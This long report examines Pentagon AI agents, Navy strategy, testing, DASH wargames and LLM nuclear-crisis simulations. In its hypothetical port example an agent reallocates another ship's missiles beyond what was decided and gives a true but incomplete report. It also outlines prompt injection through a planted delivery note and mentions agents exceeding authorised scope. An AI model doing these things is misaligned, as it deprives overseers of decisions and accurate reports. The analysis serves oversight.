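In the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, a person selects a target before the software ranks ways to strike it. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme to build AI agents that search military data continuously, without waiting for a request, and present commanders with options. An agent that can look up a ship's missiles could also reserve more of them, so such agents could affect the allocation and loading of weapons as well as the choice of targets.

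### The Pentagon's programme

Agent Network is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in the Pentagon's AI strategy, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also supports Maven, leads the work with three regional headquarters: Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. The Pentagon has since renamed the office, but its existing programmes continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

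On its website, the office (the CDAO) says the programme ranges "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. MeriTalk reports that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, which presumably means forecasting where targets will be. The Pentagon wants to eventually offer agents through one shared network, so units don't each have to build their own.

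The agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for a commander within seconds, according to *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and oversight. According to the press release, quoted in *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Washington Technology, 2026), the network "does not autonomously select" targets. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, says human judgement stays at the centre of every targeting decision.

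Those limits apply to targeting. A ship's place in the queue for missiles isn't a targeting decision, so an agent could change it without breaking either promise. Pentagon officials told MeriTalk that the network should also speed up tasks that now require people to coordinate by hand across several systems and teams. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the agents can change records or send orders in those systems, or can only read them.

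### The Navy's plan for ships out of contact

In July 2026 the Navy published its own AI strategy, a seven-page document signed by Hung Cao, the acting Secretary of the Navy. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the strategy calls for language models and agents that run directly on warships and with Marine Corps units, so that the AI keeps working when an enemy jams or cuts communications. The Navy plans to start putting generative AI on ships by the end of 2026.

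An agent that runs on board a ship can keep working when the ship can't reach servers ashore. But while the link is down, staff ashore can't see what the agent is doing or correct it, and the agent's records go out of date. It might plan a reload around missiles that another ship collected the day before.

The strategy adopts a "wartime footing" in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it want. The Decoder attributes this judgement to the Pentagon's wider AI strategy.

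Whether the judgement is right depends on the task. The Navy can lose a ship if it responds too late to an incoming missile, so some risk of error may be worth accepting. An extra hour spent on a load plan seldom matters when the crane needs ten hours to do the loading. The strategy's main measure of success is the average time from capturing data to producing a military effect. The Navy could use this measure to detect delays, but not mistakes that an agent makes quickly.

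The strategy also changes who accepts these risks. It creates an AI War Council to pre-approve wartime changes to the rules on sharing data and deploying AI, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). It also aims to "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Lower-ranking officers often know local conditions best, but they may know less about another ship's needs or how an agent reached its answer.

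### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which can only read and write text. To affect anything else, the model needs the other parts described in Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026): software tools, a memory and a control program that connects them. The tools might include a stock database, a search engine or a booking system.

A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the model writes a plan. It then writes a *tool call*, a short text that names a tool and the information to send to it. The control program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The model compares the result with the goal, revises the plan if necessary and writes another tool call. The cycle repeats until the model marks the goal as reached or stops with a request for human help.

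The memory holds notes on earlier steps, and in some agents it lasts from one job to the next. For a large job, the control program can also give parts of the work to sub-agents, each with its own instructions. Richard and colleagues note that sub-agents often report back in ordinary language, so one agent uses another's summary as evidence.

Unlike the five agents in ICODES, a language-model agent can take on a goal that its developers never anticipated. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says partway through a mission that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent identifies what evidence would help and finds that three cameras have picked up a colour matching the hostage's clothes. With older software, developers would have had to program that goal in advance.

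The Pentagon wants this flexibility for giving orders as well as for analysis. Davidovic cites a $100 million prize that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in January 2026 for software that lets people direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

### Three ships by Friday

Suppose that on Monday an officer at a naval base types, "Get three destroyers ready to sail by Friday." The base has four destroyers. Ships A and B need only fuel, ship C has 20 empty launch cells, and ship D is due to load 10 interceptors the following week. This hypothetical example does not describe how Agent Network operates.

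| Step | What the agent does | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes "ready" to mean full fuel tanks and no empty launch cells | Interprets the goal |
| 2 | Looks up the four ships and chooses A, B and C | Reads records |
| 3 | Finds 24 interceptors at the depot, 10 of them set aside for D | Reads stocks |
| 4 | Sees that the 14 spare interceptors won't fill C's 20 cells, and looks for another source | Revises the plan |
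| 5 | Books the ammunition pier and a crane for C on Wednesday | Reserves a berth |
| 6 | Moves C ahead of D in the queue for interceptors | Changes a priority |
| 7 | Tells the depot to send 20 canisters to the pier | Issues an order |
| 8 | Reports that three destroyers will be ready by Friday | Reports to the officer |

The plan is feasible. One crane can load C in ten hours at up to half an hour per cell. The final report is true, but it leaves out that the depot will have only four of the ten interceptors D needs.

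In step 1, the agent took "ready" to mean fully loaded, which put C ahead of D without the officer ever deciding that C mattered more. The Navy's readiness standard sets a minimum armament, and C might have met it with the 14 spare interceptors. A human assistant could have made the same assumption, but would have had to phone the depot and the crane team, and somebody there might have asked about D.

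### How write access turns advice into action

With read-only access, the agent is a decision-support system. It can complete steps 1 to 4 by itself, but it can only propose steps 5 to 7, and nothing happens at the pier until the officer or somebody else carries them out.

With write access, the agent can change the records that other people and programs use. The model may produce the same text with or without this access, including the same tool call to move C ahead of D. The control program either displays the request to the officer or, if the agent has write access, sends it to the depot's system. An administrator could therefore allow an advisory agent to act by changing a permission, without altering the model.

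Some of the three write actions are harder to undo than others. The officer can cancel the pier booking, although another ship may have changed its plans in the meantime. The officer can reverse the new priority just as easily on Monday, but D's crew may not learn of it until the following week. Once C has loaded the interceptors and sailed, returning them to D could take weeks.

As a precaution, a base could let the agent book piers but require a person to approve any change in priority. This would be a useful hold point only if the approval screen showed the effect on D, because an officer who saw only "Approve loading plan for ship C?" would have no reason to refuse.

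Permissions can also combine in unintended ways. An agent that can't change the queue for interceptors might book every crane slot before D's turn, which would have much the same effect as changing the queue. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent uses whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander has explicitly granted it. Whoever sets the permissions needs to consider what an agent could do with all its tools together.

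### How errors accumulate

An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can still fail often over a long job. If each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *r*ⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent would need to be about 99.95% reliable at each step to complete 20 steps without a mistake 99% of the time. Some mistakes are harmless, and an agent can fix others. For example, if the crane is already busy, the booking system rejects the request and the agent tries another day. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step, but notices and fixes half its errors, would be effectively 99.5% reliable and would get through 20 steps about 90% of the time.

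The formula assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. This is doubtful for an agent, because each result becomes part of the input for the next step. In the port example, the agent's reading of the word "ready" determined how many missiles it looked for, where it found them and what it reported.

Dependence between errors can make a flawless job more likely. Suppose that 1% of requests start with a misunderstanding that spoils all 20 steps, and that the agent otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step is right 99% of the time on average, but 99% of jobs succeed, compared with 82% if errors were independent. But in the remaining 1%, every step is wrong in the same way, so the stock request, the crane booking and the final report would all agree with one another, much as the slides and the whiteboard did at Minot.

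Dependence also makes test results harder to interpret. Richard and colleagues point out that related errors can make testers too confident in their estimates. If an agent keeps its memory between 100 trials, an early misunderstanding could affect many of them, and testers would learn less than they would from 100 trials that each started fresh. An agent can also produce different plans from the same request, so two staffs could give it the same problem and receive different answers without either making a mistake.

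Dividing work among sub-agents can introduce errors that no single agent made. One might arrange for ship C to refuel on Wednesday while another books the ammunition pier for it on the same day. Each plan works on its own, so the conflict appears only when someone combines them. A wrong claim can also seem better supported each time another agent repeats it.

An enemy could cause errors deliberately. Language models can treat text in a document as an instruction, and exploiting this is called prompt injection. For example, someone could add a sentence to a supplier's delivery note to try to make the agent change an order. A calculation that assumes errors are random would underestimate this risk, because an attacker would look for the step where an error does the most damage.

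### Davidovic's argument about human judgement

The Pentagon's answer to such errors is that a person makes the important decisions. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that this is no real safeguard for language-model agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle where people may be killed. She thinks militaries can't justifiably use such agents for those jobs now or in the foreseeable future, though she accepts that people may be able to control agents in other military work.

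She identifies four features that make agents useful and also take decisions away from people:

- **Initiative.** The agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. Even if developers write a rule about when to ask, the language model may have to interpret the rule.
- **Interpretation.** The agent decides what ambiguous reports mean. For instance, drone footage may show four vehicles where a patrol reported "a small convoy".
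- **Pursuit of goals.** The agent divides an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals, then reorders them as events change.
- **Memory.** The agent may raise its estimate of a threat because a similar radar pattern came before an earlier ambush. An observer who doesn't know that history can't easily tell whether the agent has made a mistake.

Diplomatic texts on autonomous weapons call for human judgement and control but leave much of what that means undefined. Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, a person's judgement must be a key part of the explanation for what happened. When a missile hits one building and not another, the main explanation is usually how somebody analysed the data. If an AI agent did that analysis, she argues, the judgement of the person who approved the strike explains very little of the outcome.

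One of the three objections Davidovic answers is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She agrees that people need not make every decision, but thinks an agent can depart so far from its developers' intentions that those intentions cannot explain a particular strike.

Another objection is that people can watch the agent as it works. She replies that it makes too many decisions too quickly for people to follow, so monitoring it would require another AI system. The human supervisor would then be judging whether the agents seemed to work properly rather than judging the evidence about a target.

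The objection closest to the Pentagon's position is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who receives evidence from a police officer. The officer leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent person faces trial because of what the officer left out.

The comparison is a good argument against the idea that a signature is enough. It less clearly distinguishes agents from human staff, because commanders have always depended on information that other people selected. With an agent, though, no person may have made the selection, so there may be no officer to question afterwards. A good record of the agent's searches could partly make up for this, because investigators could see which source it skipped, whereas a human analyst might not remember.

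Davidovic's argument therefore depends on whether people can reconstruct the agent's choices in time to correct them. She offers no experimental evidence on this. She also acknowledges that no public evidence shows that her main example, Lattice, battle-management software made by the company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core.

Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human approval as the central safeguard where it can't work. She also wants them to develop better tests and build some rules into the control program in a form that no language model has to interpret. In the port example, such a rule might block any tool call that would reduce another ship's reserved missiles.

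### The case for using agents

Supporters argue that the existing way of planning is dangerous. Tadross and Jonker (2026) write in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that US war plans take two years to prepare and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They argue that commanders might not have two days in a war with China. Scale AI, which employs Tadross and Jonker, is developing agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight and keep plans up to date.

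The same system could test more possibilities than a human staff has time to consider. A commander who receives one plan after a month of work may have little real choice, and could exercise more judgement with five tested plans to choose from. Agents that monitor the data all day could also detect a shortage before anyone thinks to look for it.

Tadross and Jonker are selling a product, and their claims describe what the agents are supposed to do, not how well AI planners perform in experiments. Faster planning helps only where planning causes the delay. An agent that cut the port's planning from three hours to three seconds would not make the crane any faster, though it could help the base recover if the crane broke down.

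In a paper on military doctrine, Scale AI distinguishes systems that advise, recommend or orchestrate, and suggests limiting their authority according to the task and its consequences. Logistics and planning could use more machine support sooner, while lethal decisions would need more human judgement.

The paper adds that detailed agent workflows are realistic now at headquarters with good communications. For units that are cut off, it favours narrower tools and clear fallback procedures. This is a useful caution for the Navy's plan to run agents on isolated warships, especially because it comes from a company that would benefit from selling more agents.

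### Does the argument apply to logistics?

Davidovic's explanation test can be applied to the port. The officer's request explains why three destroyers sailed on Friday, but the officer's judgement does not explain why D was six interceptors short. D was short because the agent chose a demanding meaning of "ready" and then changed the queue. On this point, Davidovic's argument about initiative and interpretation applies to this case.

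Davidovic also doubts that people can monitor an agent that combines thousands of sensor readings at high speed, but this concern applies less to the port agent. It makes eight main moves, and nothing physical has to happen for two days, so an officer could read the whole record. The facts are also easier to check, because a sailor can count the canisters in a depot, while counting can't settle whether a convoy is hostile.

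The stakes also differ, because a poor supply decision doesn't kill anyone directly and there may be time to correct it. This supports Scale AI's view that logistics can be automated further and sooner.

People have more time to correct a mistake in logistics, but less reason to notice it, because the harm may appear only months later, as with a poor load-out, and in this case on a different ship. If D fails to stop an attack, investigators may look at its radar and crew before the loading queue. The officer who approved C's loading plan may never learn of the connection.

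An agent that manages stocks could also influence targeting, if other software recommends strikes according to which ship has the right missiles nearby.

Her argument is therefore strong against a port agent that can change priorities without showing anyone the trade-offs, but weak against one that only checks stock levels and drafts options. A base could meet her minimum standard by having a named person choose between C and D after seeing what each would carry. The agent could still do the searching and booking.

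### What tests can establish

Testing has to support the promises made about Agent Network, whatever the agents end up doing. In their August 2026 review, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that established testing practice relies on eight assumptions, and that the features of agents weaken all of them.

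The table gives each assumption in plain language and applies it to the port example.

| What testers usually assume | Why a port agent might break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort the possible behaviour into classes and test a sample | Two changes to the loading queue can look alike but have very different consequences |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which records and messages to read |
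| The connected tools and systems stay the same | The base may add a new depot or sub-agent after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early choices affect later steps, and memory can carry over between trials |
| A result stays valid until somebody changes the system | The agent's memory can change its behaviour without a software update |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent can reorder its smaller goals during the job |
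| Parts that work alone will behave predictably together | Two sub-agents can send the same ship to different piers |
| A person can supervise the system | The officer may face too many proposals in too little time |

The first assumption matters a great deal for sampling. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two moves of military units. One would move a maintenance team between support areas. The other would move the unit protecting a main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester might put both in the category "reassign a unit" and examine only the harmless one.

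To judge whether a system is safe enough to use, testers need a claim about it, evidence and an argument that connects the two. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part when the system is an agent. Suppose the port agent completes 500 trials without a serious mistake. That is real evidence about the trials, but it may reveal little about the agent six months later, after its memory has grown and the base has connected it to three more databases.

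The researchers conclude that public testing methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for military planning". With better-developed methods, testers could show that an agent works within a narrower role and setting, such as drafting loading plans at one port. They could also measure how much its answers vary when it receives the same request many times.

Testers could examine the agent's steps as well as its final answer. In the port example, the agent would get full marks if testers checked only whether three ships were ready on Friday, but they could catch the change to D's reservation by examining the steps.

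Using another language model to grade those steps would save time, but the grader can make mistakes too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They consider these graders better for finding cases that need attention than for certifying a system.

For a port, the most useful of the narrower claims may be that the agent can't take certain actions. An ordinary program can check each tool call against a written rule and block calls that break the rule before they run. A rule against taking another ship's reserved missiles without approval is fairly easy to write and test, but a rule against weakening the fleet is much harder because the program would need a precise definition of "weakening".

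Some evidence can come only from watching the agent in use, so approval would have to be temporary. The Navy could require a new review whenever someone connected another database to the agent, or after a fixed number of months, and name the person responsible for ordering it. Repeated reviews would be hard to reconcile with a strategy that puts speed first, particularly on a ship whose agent had been out of contact with its reviewers.

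The review has important limits. Richard and colleagues compared published descriptions of testing with the known features of agents, but ran no experiments on agents. Much of the literature they used is older than military agents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems they describe. They identify threats to human supervision but leave methods for testing that supervision to later research, so the review offers no way to check the Pentagon's promise that human judgement will remain at the centre of targeting.

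## Experiments with AI planners and simulated crises

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run trials in which military crews and software plan for the same kinds of fictional battle. Separately, researchers have had language models run fictional countries during a crisis, or asked them what a leader should do next. The Air Force mainly tested whether the software could produce workable plans quickly, while the crisis researchers studied how readily models threatened or used force.

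### The DASH trials

The Air Force calls its trials the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas watching air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and writing tools to help them. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each trial covers a small part of that scheme.

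In April 2025 the new software tools listed the actions a crew could take against something it had detected. The battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Because the new software always came second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

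In the July trial, the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. In September, crews from the US, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action, which also include routes, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a successor trial in May 2026, called MASH, which linked all three tasks.

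| Trial | Coding teams | Crews without the tools | With the tools, or the tools alone | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: possible actions | 5 | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid answers | Software errors on par with people's |
| July 2025: choice of weapon | 7 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About 70% for one company's tool; errors overall on par with people's |
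| September 2025: courses of action | 7 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| May 2026: all three | 7 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes, by one officer's account | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figure; analysis still under way in July |

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the trials, gave the times for July. Breaking Defense calculated from them that the software produced plans 400 times faster (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that its recommendations came 16 times faster. The two officers may have been timing different things, since a computer can write a plan in under a second but a crew then has to read it and decide.

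Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and more plans take longer to read. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be unworkable. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a crew might read only the first three, and how often those three work matters most. Ohlund gave a validity rate for all of one company's recommendations but not for the top-ranked ones.

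### How the Air Force compared people with software

The September result, 97% for software against 48% for military planners, is the strongest evidence so far that software can beat planners at part of their job. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software.

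The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The best tool was identified from the results, so part of its lead could be luck. A fairer test would run the same tool on new scenarios or compare it with the best crew.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. Most knew Air Force operations, but the problems included protecting a disabled Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables showing how likely each missile was to defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered details under pressure, but the best tools retained everything.

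The tools also had human help. The company that made the best one had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Neither the 19-minute nor the one-minute figure includes that work, which somebody would have to repeat in a war whenever the guidance changed. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

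At MASH, the battle managers judged the tools with the developers sitting directly behind them. This setup helps developers improve a tool quickly, but it is a poor way to measure the tool because the judges helped shape it. The organisers reported a large rise in the number and quality of plans during the second week, by which time the developers had improved the tools and the crews had had a week's practice.

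The Air Force announced another DASH trial in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speeds or validity rates for the trial. The scenarios included logistics and changes to the rules of engagement. Ohlund wants to move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command, but judges will find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

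### Why a fast plan can be unworkable

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave an example of a July error. The software could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was too cloudy for the sensor to work. The weapon, aircraft and target in such a plan all exist, so checking for invented facts won't catch the error. The checker has to know that clouds can block the sensor and look at the forecast.

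The organisers reported no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) in September, but there could still have been omissions like the one in July. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% result is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the cloud problem.

A plan can also fail because one of its parts is missing. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, told DefenseScoop that a strike might need two weapons on separate aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link together. Judges who rate plans one at a time will miss conflicts between them, such as two workable plans that can't be carried out at once because both need the same intelligence aircraft.

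Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager can prepare options for a space or cyber operation but has no authority to order one, so a plan that the software wrote in eight seconds may still have to wait for another commander's permission.

The July simulation included Arleigh Burke destroyers, so a tool could suggest using a ship's missiles to an Air Force crew that knew little about ships. The tool would need data on what was in the launch cells and what the ship had to keep for its own defence. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' equipment. He saw this as a reason to have such software, because it suggests options he wouldn't think of. But his lack of training also makes him less able to spot a bad suggestion about a ship.

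Linking AI tools adds another source of error, because mistakes can build up from one tool to the next, as they do over an AI agent's steps. At MASH, one tool listed possible actions, another matched weapons to them and a third built the full plan. The third tool might catch some mistakes, but it can't restore a good option that the first one left out. In July, according to Mohan, the tools sometimes failed to recognise a particular message, and a later tool would have no way to detect the omission. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the Air Force succeeded in linking different companies' software, but this doesn't by itself make the combined plans reliable.

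### Language models in simulated crises

In the DASH trials somebody else had already decided to fight. Crisis simulations leave that decision to the model.

In an early experiment, Rivera and co-authors (2024) had language models run invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the study, reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and co-authors compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

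In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that side.

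The table gives the share of games in which each model reached at least a given level. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
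| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row makes GPT-5.2 look more extreme than it was. Its 14% represents two games, and in both the accident rule turned a lesser choice into all-out war. One was a final nuclear warning, but the other was already an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini's 7% represents one game, in which it chose all-out war itself.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

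Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and Scale AI, tested models with single questions instead of games. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

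The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games rather than turns. His games averaged roughly 16 turns. If a model had a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independent of the other turns, it would do so at least once in about 26% of games that long, still well below the 64% to 86% that he found. Much of the difference probably comes from the setting, since his models had opponents who attacked them and territory to lose.

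### Loading as a signal to a rival

A country usually has to prepare before it uses force, and a rival may see the preparations. Outsiders watching a crane load missiles onto a ship can seldom tell an interceptor from a Tomahawk cruise missile, so a navy that loads interceptors to protect its ships can look as if it is preparing to attack.

How alarming it looks when a navy loads its ships depends on how unusual that is. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that an attack is coming, and that a navy planning one would be seen loading ships 90% of the time. If the navy would be seen loading 60% of the time when it isn't planning an attack, seeing it load should raise the rival's estimate only to 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 14%. If it would be seen loading only 10% of the time when it isn't planning an attack, the estimate should rise to 50%.

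Planning software could change this pattern without anybody intending it. An optimiser set to shorten the queue at a port might schedule six ships for loading in one week instead of one a week for six weeks. The plan would be better by every measure in the program, but a rival could mistake it for mobilisation. To prevent this, someone would have to add a limit on simultaneous loading or have an officer who follows the crisis approve the timetable.

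A government may also want its rival to notice that it is loading a ship. Payne draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a threat is more credible when a country communicates its resolve and restricts its own future options. Loading a ship can do both, because the navy can't quickly undo it. But the rival may respond with preparations of its own. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to nuclear strikes. This suggests that AI advisers often won't treat a show of force as a reason to back down, although conventional loading may not have the same effect.

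Payne's counts only partly separate preparations from the use of weapons. His lowest nuclear level combines alerts, posturing and demonstrations, so the totals in the table don't show how often a model moved or readied missiles. The nuclear count also excludes conventional preparations, such as loading a destroyer with Tomahawks. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Claude wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and de-escalated. In the same scenario, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn, the only time it did so.

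Jensen and colleagues gave the models no separate option for deployment. A model could not choose to load ships without threatening anyone, because it had to choose between "no escalation" and a threat. Its answer would therefore be weak evidence of whether it would recommend the loading or consider how a rival might react.

A game could directly test how often loading weapons leads to an attack. One side would load interceptors, load land-attack missiles or leave its ships alone, and the other side would see only whether a crane was working. Researchers could also test whether openly announcing a defensive load made any difference.

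### Objections to the simulations

Some of the aggression may come from the prompts. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model that behaved erratically in that role was partly doing as instructed. Payne also reports that models reasoned about a closing window of opportunity in every game about a rising power, but the scenario for those games already described the opportunity as one that might not come again.

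Payne used seven scenarios, and the same model behaved very differently from one to another. He concludes that testers need to vary the time pressure as well as the opponent, because a model that looks restrained without a deadline may not stay restrained under one. Jensen and colleagues measured the effect of wording more directly by asking each escalation question with and without sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. The added sentences raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models. They also used real countries, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

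Critics can also object to fixed lists of actions, because a real adviser might suggest a phone call or a pause, or ask for better intelligence. Jensen and colleagues reply that a fixed list lets them change one thing at a time and compare hundreds of thousands of answers, and that military planners give leaders a short list of options too. They also repeated some questions with "None of the above" added. Payne's list included concessions, so his models could choose them.

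A list of actions may also make a model look safer than it is, because the model can't take any action that the researchers left out. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had acted outside their authorised scope.

The simulations also leave out the staff around a leader. In a real crisis, officers and diplomats would question a model's advice, and most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues say that their format isn't meant to reproduce how anyone uses or should use these models, but that they study them because models may still influence the assessments and options that reach a leader. That is a reasonable justification, but another experiment is needed, in which human staff receive a model's advice and researchers record what they reject. The DASH trials include human staff, but they don't cover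 the decision to go to war, as the crisis studies do.

Companies replace their models quickly, so findings about one version may not apply to the next. Payne published in February 2026, and Jensen and colleagues were reporting on newer versions of Claude and Gemini by August. Payne replies that his models' styles resembled those of an earlier generation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a much simpler game in which Gemini was also ruthless and OpenAI's models were also cooperative. The resemblance suggests that styles may persist across versions, but GPT-5.2's behavior changed under deadlines, which makes a general description of a model's style hard to rely on.

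Even a single version of a model can give inconsistent advice. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers to the same prompt agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so part of the disagreement comes from the method. An officer who asks a model once wouldn't see this disagreement. Asking five times would reveal when the recommendation was unstable, although five matching answers could still be wrong.

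## Missile launchers without crews

The US Navy and Army are developing missile launchers with nobody aboard. An officer who doubts a computer's plan can usually call the people beside the launcher and ask what they see, but with these launchers the call would go to a crew kilometres away or further. "Autonomous" in the programmes' names mostly describes how the vehicle moves. A remote operator still ordered the launch in the Army's live-fire tests, but it is unclear who ordered it in the Navy's best-known test.

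### Ranger's missile launch

In early September 2021 the Pentagon released a short video of an SM-6 missile launching from an experimental ship called Ranger. Ranger was a 59-metre supply vessel that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office had converted to run without a crew. The SM-6 can hit aircraft, missiles and ships. According to Scott's *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype*, the launch probably took place in late 2020.

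The missile came from a container on the aft deck that holds four launch cells. The cells tilted upright and one missile launched, using target data from outside the ship. TWZ's *Video of Ghost Fleet Ship Firing an SM-6 Missile* describes a possible fleet of many such ships, spread over great distances, that could fire at targets found by aircraft, satellites or destroyers, even if the ships' own sensors never detected them.

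In October 2020, Ranger travelled about 4,700 miles from Alabama to California and steered itself for 97% of the way, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel* (2021). The Navy's top officer said it had suffered "a couple of small casualties", meaning breakdowns. Its sister ship Nomad later steered itself for 98% of 4,421 nautical miles, according to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021). Both ships went through the Panama Canal in manual mode.

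The Pentagon did not say who ordered the launch, where that person was, or whether anyone was on board to prepare the missile. The test is good evidence that the Navy can launch an SM-6 from a container on a small ship, but much weaker evidence that it can check, arm and fire one with nobody on board.

### Thirty vessels on order

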